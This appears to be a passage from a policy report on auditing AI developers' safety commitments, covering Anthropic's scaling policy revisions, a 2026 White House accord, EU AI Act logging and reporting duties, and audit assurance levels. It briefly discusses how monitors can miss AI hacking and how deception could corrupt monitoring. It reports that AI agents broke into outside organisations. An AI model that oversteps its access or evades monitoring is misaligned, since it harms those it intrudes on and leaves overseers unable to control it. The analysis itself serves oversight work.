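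These critics may mean that Anthropic violated the old policy while it was in force, or that it withdrew a promise people had relied on. To establish the first charge, an auditor would need records showing that the company kept scaling after its safeguards had fallen behind, and the public has no such records. Nobody disputes the second, but withdrawal isn't a breach in the narrow sense, particularly as the original policy also committed Anthropic to updating it regularly. Still, a company has the most to lose from pausing when competitors are close behind, so a promise it can withdraw for that reason gives little protection in the situation people wanted it for.

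Publishing the policy at least made the withdrawal easy to see, because Anthropic had dated each version and critics could compare the old text with the new. By contrast, even after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, people were still arguing about what the company had promised in its 20% compute pledge.

#### The roadmap and risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safety work, and Risk Reports. The policy covers what the reports must contain, when Anthropic must produce them, what it may redact and how external reviewers gain access.

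On 2 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on whether changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals are definite enough for someone inside the company to check, but outsiders have only the announcement, since one of the two is an internal document. The first goal was also easy to meet, because a company can launch a project that later fails. Anthropic has since replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

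The Risk Reports are more promising for an auditor. Version 3.2, of 29 April, authorised Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, to request an external review of a report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so outsiders gain no right to demand anything, but management can't choose its reviewers alone.

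Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Auditors can manage frequent amendments if they can tell which version applied on a given day, and the policy's changelog gives the dates. The rewrite replaced a strong promise that outsiders couldn't check with weaker ones that they can partly check. Whether this was an improvement depends on how likely one thinks Anthropic was to ever pause.

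The original policy may have had its largest effect outside the company. GovAI counts eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks and describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If so, an unaudited promise helped produce binding rules that outlasted it.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text, which has four layers of "controls and audits" followed by a promise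 to keep meeting.

| What each company promises | Evidence named | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust internal controls" to monitor models and ensure that they don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways" | None | What counts as robust; who decides which access was unintended |
| An internal team to ensure that the controls work and that problems get fixed | None | The team's powers; how soon it must fix a problem |
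| An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" | An assessment, by implication | How often; what the auditor may examine; who may read the result |
| An independent board committee to oversee the controls | Reports from the internal teams and the auditors | What the reports must contain; whether anyone else may read them |
| Regular meetings with the other signatories to set standards | None | When the standards are due |

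The clause on the board committee comes closest to providing evidence that outsiders could check, but its reports go only to members of the company's own board. Unless a company chooses to publish the reports, this is a governance-only commitment.

The auditor's clause has a different weakness, because "operating as intended" makes the company's own intentions the standard. If a company designed its monitoring system to inspect one in every thousand of a model's actions, the system could work exactly as intended and miss almost every attempt at hacking, and the auditor could truthfully report that it had passed. Homewood and colleagues would call this a compliance review without an adequacy review. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text also specifies no common auditor and no single testing method. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative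 Solution* welcomes this flexibility but asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are "robust".

The words about hacking are useful because, if a model breaks into another organisation's systems, the victim's server logs are evidence that the developer neither wrote nor controls. One such break-in could show that the developer's controls had failed, although the developer might reply that even robust controls sometimes fail.

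The government and the companies added some dates on 3 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a White House statement with these deadlines:

- by 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls
- by 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for the controls
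- by the same date, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance

Anyone can check whether a company announced a process by the end of December. A signed contract would prove that a company hired an auditor, but the public would have to rely on the company or the auditor to disclose it. The companies write the standards themselves, so they could put almost anything in them. And if the committee never met, that wouldn't clearly break a promise to aim for a meeting.

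These dates still improve on the 2023 commitments, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats as a forerunner of the Accord. Those commitments did not assign an outside auditor to check whether the companies' controls worked. The law firm also warns that the promise to set standards together may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

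Governments still collect looser pledges. In the November 2026 Paris call for AI safety and security, ten companies agreed to permit some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments hadn't signed, and that it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

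### How a promise can work without an audit

A company may still keep an unaudited commitment because it wants to go on dealing with the people who heard it, because the promise helps it organise its work, because its staff would object to a breach, or because the law punishes false statements.

#### Repeated dealing and reputation

Economists use the term relational contract for an informal agreement that the parties keep because each values the future relationship. Suppose a developer has promised a bank thorough testing. Skipping the tests would save $2 million, but if the bank found out, it would take away business worth $10 million. On money alone, the developer should keep its promise if the chance of discovery is above 20%, since 20% of $10 million is $2 million. More generally, the promise holds if

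gain from breaking it < chance of discovery × cost of discovery.

An audit works mainly by making a breach more likely to be discovered, but a relational contract can also depend on events that the parties can observe but can't prove to an outsider, such as hurried work that the bank's engineers notice on a visit.

The same inequality suggests that reputation will fail when a developer would lose more by keeping a commitment than by breaking it. A developer that paused for six months might lose billions of dollars and its place in the market, and few customers would punish it that severely for carrying on. Anthropic's explanation that it dropped its promise because of competition fits this pattern. People who might die in an attack with an AI-designed weapon can't punish the developer by withdrawing their business, because they aren't its customers. Vague wording weakens the incentive further,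 because a breach does little harm to a company's reputation if nobody can agree that it took place.

#### Coordination and staff

Employees can also learn from a company's published policy what they need to prepare. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, which made someone responsible for the policy. Karnofsky complained that the old requirements distorted safety work, and he wanted to remove them because people inside the company were acting on them. His complaint is some of the better evidence that the requirements had an effect. It doesn't establish that the effect was good, and he evidently thought that some of it wasn't.

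Employees can also use a written commitment to challenge their managers. They see more than outsiders do, and it is easier to object that a decision breaks company policy than that it is unwise. The people who told Kahn about OpenAI's compute pledge could compare what the team received with the published figure of 20%, but their accounts became public only in the month that OpenAI disbanded the team. Anthropic employees' assurances to outsiders suggest that some of them took the pause commitment seriously, but the company still removed it.

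#### Laws against deceptive statements

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which can include claiming to follow a practice they don't follow. The Cato Institute argues that by making the Accord public, the signatories may have enabled the FTC to punish them for failing to live up to it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman is one of the officials leading the White House's new AI task force.

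Of the four mechanisms, this is probably the strongest for statements of fact. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an external auditor, an investigator with the power to demand documents could find out. The mechanism is weaker for evaluative statements such as "our controls are robust". It also does little about promises that a company withdraws openly, because a company that sincerely promises to pause and later announces a change of mind hasn't obviously deceived anyone.

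Liability for specific statements may encourage vague ones, since a company's lawyers can reduce the risk by removing a number or date. The Cato Institute instead worries that the Accord sets no limits on what the government may do to a company it considers in breach. It concludes that the Accord's enforceability "remains to be seen".

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Older industries have a longer record of making commitments without audits. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Four years later, the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. In its early years, the programme required no outside certification, and members were unlikely to be punished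 for ignoring the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the figures on toxic releases that American plants have to report by law. The companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in their part of the industry. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures they improved more slowly.

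The programme may have done better on safety. In two 2013 papers, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership increased toxic pollution from companies' plants but reduced the likelihood of accidents. This makes some sense if companies mostly keep the promises that serve their own interests, because an explosion destroys the owner's plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Both results depend on statistical methods to separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, so they are less certain than a simple comparison of numbers would suggest.

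The association later required members to be certified by outside auditors. King and Lenox's data end before that change, so their study compares an unaudited programme with no programme and can't show what audits would have added.

Like the chemical industry, the AI industry wrote its own codes when accidents had made regulation more likely. But relatively few developers build frontier models, whereas the chemical industry had many companies, in and out of the programme. An AI developer that breaks a promise is therefore easier to notice than a small chemical firm that does, so concern for reputation should do more to make developers keep their promises.

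The larger difference is in the data. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law made members and non-members report the same kind of releases every year. AI developers have no comparable public record of harm or near misses, so Wang and colleagues had to score disclosures instead of results. The worst outcomes the frameworks address are also meant never to happen, so even a complete record of past harm might contain too few cases to distinguish careful companies from lucky ones. And because the Accord's signatories include most of the leading American developers, a researcher measuring its effect would have few similar companies to compare them with.

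## How laws, codes and company frameworks tie duties to records

Unlike a voluntary pledge, a law can require a company to write a record, keep it and show it to someone outside. Some AI laws specify a document, a deadline and a recipient, while others require a company to follow its own policy without specifying a record of whether it did.

### Ten duties compared

The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply mainly to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

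California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on large developers of frontier models. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy binds only Anthropic.

| Duty | Record required | Writer | Who may see it | Decision rule | What is missing |
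|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11: document a high-risk system before selling it | Technical file | Provider | Authorities | The file must cover a fixed list of topics | How good each entry must be |
| AI Act, Article 12: build in automatic logging | Event logs | The system | Authorities, on a reasoned request | The system can log relevant events | For most systems, which events to log |
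| AI Act, Article 17: run a quality management system | Written policies and procedures | Provider | Authorities | The documents must cover a fixed list of topics | A named record that staff followed them |
| AI Act, Article 19: keep the logs | Logs under the provider's control | The system | Authorities, on a reasoned request | At least six months | A period tied to when disputes arise |
| EU code: report on a model before release | Model Report | Developer, with any outside evaluators' reports | The EU's AI Office | Delivered by the release date, with limited extensions | When a justification is good enough |
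| EU code: report serious incidents | Initial, intermediate and final reports | Developer | The AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm | A record of when the developer became aware |
| SB 53: publish and follow a safety framework | The framework | Developer | Anyone, with redactions | Publication is easy to check | A record that the developer followed it |
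| RAISE Act: report safety incidents | Incident report | Developer | A state oversight office | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A record of when the developer determined this |
| ISO/IEC 42001: log events at least while a system is in use | Event logs | The organisation's systems | The organisation and any certifying auditor | Logging is on during use | Which events to log |
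| Anthropic's policy: issue Risk Reports | Risk Report | Anthropic | Anyone, with redactions; some outside reviewers | Anthropic's own timetable and list of contents | A test for whether the risk analysis is adequate |

Most of these decision rules depend on dates or on whether a document exists. An auditor can easily compare the date of a Model Report with the date of a release. The code also requires "a detailed justification" of why the model's risks are acceptable, and two auditors could disagree about whether a justification is good enough.

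Even a reporting deadline can be hard to audit when its start depends on the developer's judgment. The RAISE Act's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Suppose a monitoring alert fires on a Monday, and the safety team takes a week to conclude that a model caused a breach. A report three days later would be on time, although ten days had passed since the alert. The EU code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. It also applies when the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the breach, which leaves less room for a slow investigation to delay the report. Both rules would be easier to audit if they named a record that starts the clock, such as the first entry in the developer's incident tracker.

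California's SB 53 has the widest gap between duty and record. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a developer that breaches its own policy can also be breaking the law. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the statute names no record that would show whether the developer complied, so the evidence depends on what each company's framework specifies.

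### EU dates and the Commission's powers

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that legislators dropped a plan to link these dates to technical standards, so the deadlines will apply even if the standards aren't ready. Providers may therefore have to decide what an adequate log contains before an official standard is available.

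Developers' duties under the rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier, on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls, access to models and requests for information among the Commission's enforcement actions. The Commission can also impose fines.

The Commission's AI Office began using these powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. His law firm represents model providers, which makes him a better source for the date than Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which gives 29 August, a Saturday. Mondaq describes two sets of requests:

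- Some developers of advanced models had to answer questions about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models in use.
- More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules and supply summaries of their training data. These companies had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and that a request doesn't establish a breach.

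The Commission hasn't named the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that they include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations. The AI Office reportedly sent the requests after judging the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Researchers who scored the White House commitments could use only what companies chose to publish, whereas the AI Office could ask for more. However, its legal authority in this case is uncertain because experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

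How much a company must answer is also somewhat unclear. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies needn't answer simple requests about certain AI systems, although the Commission can fine them for a misleading reply. It describes the Commission's power over general-purpose models as stronger, because that power includes requiring documents that demonstrate compliance.

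If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying reporting by Heise, says the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements alone.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Most of the duties in the table let the company assess itself. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the AI Act requires the provider to check its own system against the requirements and declare that it conforms. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at planned intervals. An organisation that wants a certificate must also have an outside body audit it, but the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe.

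SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently meet the reporting requirement by saying so.

The EU code goes further by requiring that qualified outside evaluators test a model in addition to the developer's own staff. Its definition of "independent external" excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. A developer needs no outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable.

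A developer that uses either exception has to justify it in its Model Report. The AI Office can therefore ask to see the public call and the applications, which are better evidence than a statement that no evaluator was available. The code is looser on security. It calls for outside reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer is the first to judge whether its expertise is inadequate.

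The code also gives the AI Office a small check on the developer's own tests. Each Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If the developer had scored one run in ten wrongly, five random samples would contain none of the errors 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the developer still draws them. To check that the selection was random, the AI Office would need the full list of runs.

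The 2025 versions of two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt with outside assessors rather than records. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. Each organisation would have proposed its own plan for assessing models, so the evidence a developer needed could have depended on which certifier it chose. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could help a company find an auditor, but the auditor would still need a criterion and records to check whether the company had met an obligation.

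### Publication and disclosure on request

Publication lets anyone compare what a company says with what they know. An employee who reads a published framework may realise that her team didn't follow it. Readers can also argue about what the framework means, as they did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But a company will leave out whatever could help a thief or a competitor. SB 53 deals with this sensibly by requiring a developer that redacts a document to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator can then compare that information with the public version.

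Under the EU code, developers report mainly to the regulator. They give the AI Office the unredacted framework and a Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require. The public gets summaries "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, a condition developers can interpret in their own favour. Outsiders therefore have to trust the AI Office to notice problems and act on them.

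Disclosure on request is weaker than automatic delivery because someone has to know what to ask for. One of the most useful records under the code is the developer's assessment of its own framework, which is normally due at least every 12 months and must include any cases where the developer didn't follow the framework, and why. Developers must send the AI Office their frameworks and updates within five business days, but the notification rule doesn't mention these assessments, so the AI Office may need to request them.

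The code also requires developers to track their key risk decisions, but lets them wait to compile this information until the AI Office asks for it. That saves work, but the AI Office should ask for the original emails, minutes and test results along with any summary written later. The code sets a ten-year retention period for descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures, but no separate period for records of these decisions.

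Its drafters wrote that relevant information is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of a serious incident. Developers must therefore track this information beforehand and keep what they gather for at least five years.

### A log that settles the question

Article 12 of the AI Act leaves the contents of most logs open. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems* requires that a system be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to monitoring of its operation by the organisation that uses it. A recruitment system could log the time of every session and every software error, which would be relevant to monitoring, without recording whether a person had reviewed a particular rejection.

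The Act is much more precise about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must record at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act generally requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. An auditor can therefore look up a match and see who verified it. The log would be little help in measuring how often the system missed someone, because the Act requires it to include the input only for searches that produced a match.

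A short retention period can also make a good log useless. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Someone who applied for a job in January and first suspected discrimination in September might find that the provider had deleted the relevant entries. The provider could be in breach if six months was too short for a recruitment system, but the Act leaves the provider to judge first what period is appropriate.

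### How security standards attach evidence to controls

Security assessors have a more systematic way to connect requirements with evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. Its companion, SP 800-53A, whose current edition dates from 2022, gives a procedure for assessing each control. Assessors can examine documents and records, interview the people responsible, or test whether a mechanism behaves as it should.

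One control limits failed attempts to log in. The organisation first has to fill in the blanks, for example by allowing five failed attempts in 15 minutes before the system locks the account for half an hour. The assessor can then:

- examine the written policy, the system's settings and its audit records
- interview the administrators who manage accounts
- test the lock by entering a wrong password six times

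Each method can catch problems the others miss. The settings might be correct while a software fault stops the lock from working, which the test would reveal. The test shows only that the lock works today, but the audit records may show whether it worked in March. NIST also has assessors choose how deeply to look and how many items to cover, so that a quick check of one server isn't mistaken for a thorough assessment of the whole company.

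For each part of a control, the assessor records "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" can mean that the control failed or that the assessor couldn't get enough information. In Zhao's terms, it combines "contradicted" with "undecidable", so a reader has to check the assessor's reasons to learn which one applies.

The EU code's security appendix lists controls but not procedures for assessing them. For example, it calls for "a secure internal registry" of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's parameters. Following NIST's approach, an assessor could examine the registry, interview the engineers who move models between data centres, and scan storage systems for unregistered copies.

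Such procedures are harder to write for claims about dangerous capabilities because, unlike with an account lock, experts don't agree on the right tests.

### Koch's translation method

Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 don't specify what software should do when an AI agent is about to send money or delete a file. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for turning their general aims into specific controls. His example is an agent that compares suppliers' quotes and drafts purchase orders. The method has five steps:

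1. Extract the objective from the standard or policy, such as "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders".
2. Rewrite it as a tuple, a fixed list of seven parts: ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. These are the actor, the type of action, the resource or outside effect at stake, the condition, the decision, the evidence to produce and the accountable owner.
3. Judge whether software can enforce the rule while the agent runs. This works best when the software can see the action beforehand, the rule is crisp, an interruption is tolerable, and a later review would come too late.
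4. Assign the rule to one or more layers. People set the objective and its exceptions in the governance layer, limit what the agent can reach in the design layer, block or allow actions in the runtime layer, and review the results in the assurance layer.
5. Name the evidence and the owner.

The vendor rule scores well in step 3 because a program can compare the vendor's number with an approved list before the order goes out. The evidence is a signed trace of the lookup, the decision and the order. Koch also requires that the ranking of suppliers remain "fair, explainable, and contestable", which scores badly because it calls for judgement. He assigns this requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review.

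The tuple names the record, which is part of an evidence hook, but it doesn't specify who writes the record or who may see it. The owner is the person accountable for the control and may not help produce the evidence.

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reduce the third step to four yes-or-no questions. Can the system observe the event in time (O)? Can it decide whether the rule holds (D)? Can it intervene early enough without defeating the task (T)? Can somebody reconstruct the evidence later (A)? A requirement is a candidate for runtime enforcement if the answers to O, D and T are all yes. If any of those answers is no but the answer to A is yes, the requirement is mainly for auditors to check. Requirements that depend on contested values are left to human judgment.

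They also propose a minimum action-evidence bundle, seven items that a system should save whenever an agent takes an action with outside consequences. In one of their examples, a purchasing agent waits for approval as it should, but the system saves the approval without recording who gave it or the budget at the time. As a result, nobody can show that the purchase was proper, even if it was.

Both papers are proposals, and neither reports a trial. Koch and Wellbrock built theirs from 24 sources that they classified by hand. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether different assessors would apply the four questions consistently.

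### Applying the method to Article 12

Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to screen job applications and send rejections, and requires a recruiter to approve every rejection before the agent sends it. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of such systems but doesn't require this specific approval. Article 12 of the Act requires the system to support logging but doesn't settle what the log should contain.

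The objective in step 1 is to log events that let the employer monitor the agent. To make this checkable, the employer must choose a specific question, such as "Did a recruiter approve each rejection before the agent sent it?" That question is much narrower than Article 12, and even a perfect answer wouldn't show whether the rejections were fair. Koch warns about this kind of narrowing and suggests evaluating each control by whether it preserves the original objective's meaning.

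In the tuple, the agent is the actor, sending a rejection is the action, and the applicant's candidacy is at stake. The condition is that a signed-in recruiter has approved this rejection. If the condition is met, the system allows the email; otherwise it refers the case to a recruiter. The evidence is the approval and a trace of the decision, and the owner is the head of recruitment.

The rule suits runtime enforcement because the system can check for an approval before it sends anything, and because an applicant may accept another job before anyone corrects a wrongful rejection. At the design layer, the agent's account should be able to send email only through the gate that checks for approval. At the assurance layer, a reviewer could check the logs each month.

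The bundle then sets out what the system should save for each rejection.

| Item in the bundle | What the employer would save | A suitable writer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | The agent's account and the vacancies it may handle | The company's login server |
| Policy and decision | The version of the approval rule, and the result "allow" | The approval gate |
| State before the action | A hash of the application and the selection criteria at that moment | The applicant database |
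| Proposed action | The recipient and the exact text of the email | The approval gate |
| Approval or exception | Which recruiter approved this text, and when | The approval server |
| Outside effect | The message's identification number | The mail gateway |
| Link between the records | A shared number that appears in all of them | Every system above |

The third column is an addition to Koch and Wellbrock's bundle, which lists the items and gives examples but doesn't assign a writer to each one. The suggested writers are all separate from the agent's software. The approval covers the exact text, so an auditor would notice if the agent rewrote a draft after a recruiter approved it.

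With these records, an auditor could check any one rejection. To check all of them, the auditor would also need a complete list of rejections. The mail gateway could list emails, but an agent can reject someone without sending one, for example by ranking an applicant 900th out of 1,000 so that no recruiter opens the file. The employer could include these cases by defining a rejection as any application no longer under consideration when the vacancy closes, and by taking the list from the applicant database.

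The employer would still have to add a decision rule. It could adapt the one in Zhao's email case by replacing the list of deliveries with the list of rejections. The employer should also keep the records for longer than six months, at least until the deadline for bringing a discrimination claim has passed.

### Machine-readable compliance records

A compliance record is machine-readable if software can check its contents without a person interpreting prose. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a NIST format for security controls and assessment results, and adds 16 fields for AI. These include the metric, the threshold, the reason for choosing it, and whether a failure should stop the work.

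The first demonstration used a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants and five rules. One rule required a ratio comparing outcomes for different age groups to exceed 0.50. The ratio was 0.286, so the software recorded a failure and opened an item for someone to fix. It could also have halted the model's training. This approach helps an auditor because someone writes the rule down before the check, and the software creates the evidence as the work happens. Fingerprints of the data and the model also help the auditor establish which version the company checked.

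A record in a valid format can still have the wrong contents. The same demonstration reports a pass for gender, with a ratio of 0.818 against a threshold of 0.80. But the paper's breakdown by group gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The two ratios may describe different parts of the data, and someone would have to investigate which one the rule should have used.

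The paper also matches the AI Act's logging duty to control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns verification and validation. The standard deals with event logs in A.6.2.8. Software that relied on this mapping would look for evidence in the wrong place every time. (The lead author works for the company that makes the software.)

In *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, Sharma and Kunkel (2026) turn obligations into rules that software checks against the records of each decision. They tested the idea on an AI system that divides computing time among research groups. One record passed the rules they had written for the United States and China but failed those for the EU because it lacked an explanation. Their method makes it easy to check the same evidence against several laws. People still have to interpret the laws and approve the rules. The 24 test runs used evidence the researchers had made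 by hand.

Sharma and Kunkel also warn that a rule may silently fail to match the type of record it is meant to check. The AI service supplies the evidence about its own decisions, so to notice an omission, an auditor would need a separate list of the computing jobs that ran.

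## What auditors need besides records

Even with complete records, an audit needs an auditor who has permission to see them, has no strong reason to prefer one verdict, is skilled enough to interpret the evidence, and is free to publish the result. Any one of these conditions can be missing when the other three are met. For example, a skilled evaluator with full access may have signed a contract that lets the developer block the report, and a regulator with all the necessary legal powers may employ nobody who can read a training log.

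### Access and the AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which link an auditor's access to the conclusions the auditor can draw. The level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

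| Level | Typical length and access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents, the company's own statements | "We found no evidence that this system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks" | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; anything the company conceals |
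| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release procedure for this model" | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | "The company carried out no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
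| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | "The company complied, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in it, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000 for the cheapest AAL-1 engagement to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

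Suppose an auditor wants to check the promise "we will test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release". At AAL-1, the auditor could read the test report for one model and run some separate tests. At AAL-2, the auditor could rerun a sample of the developer's own tests and check whether staff had picked only the flattering results. Neither level would reliably reveal a model the company had trained but never disclosed. To find one, the auditor would need something like compute accounting, which tracks a company's use of computing power closely enough to expose a large hidden training run.

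Brundage and colleagues also warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from accurate findings about what they examined. An auditor might find the public version of a model well protected while staff use an internal version with fewer filters and wider permissions. The company might also loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when any assumption stops being true.

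When readers overlook such limits, the result is what accountants call the audit expectation gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what the auditor undertook to do. Many investors, for instance, expect a financial audit to uncover any fraud, although the auditor offers only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The gap could be wider for AI. A headline such as "Independent auditor clears new model" could rest on an AAL-1 engagement, in which the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues concede that some industries wouldn't call this an audit. Printing the level next to the conclusion would help, but only for readers who know what the levels mean.

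Under one proposal, the auditor would draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason. This is harsher than the disclaimer of conclusion that ISAE 3000 may require when evidence is missing.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. A randomly chosen half or so switched to a new system with several changes:

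- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee
- independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a step called a back-check
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so lack of skill can't have been the main cause of the false readings under the old one.

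This is a good reason to doubt audits by firms that the auditee picks and pays. It is weaker evidence for any particular remedy, because the researchers introduced the changes together and can't say how much each one contributed. Gujarat also had several things that AI lacks: a numerical limit, a way to measure it that engineers agreed on, and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it. It had enough audit firms to assign at random, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

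Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first evaluator's tests on a stored copy of the model. This check would catch invented or careless results, but not a set of tests that both evaluators wrongly considered adequate.

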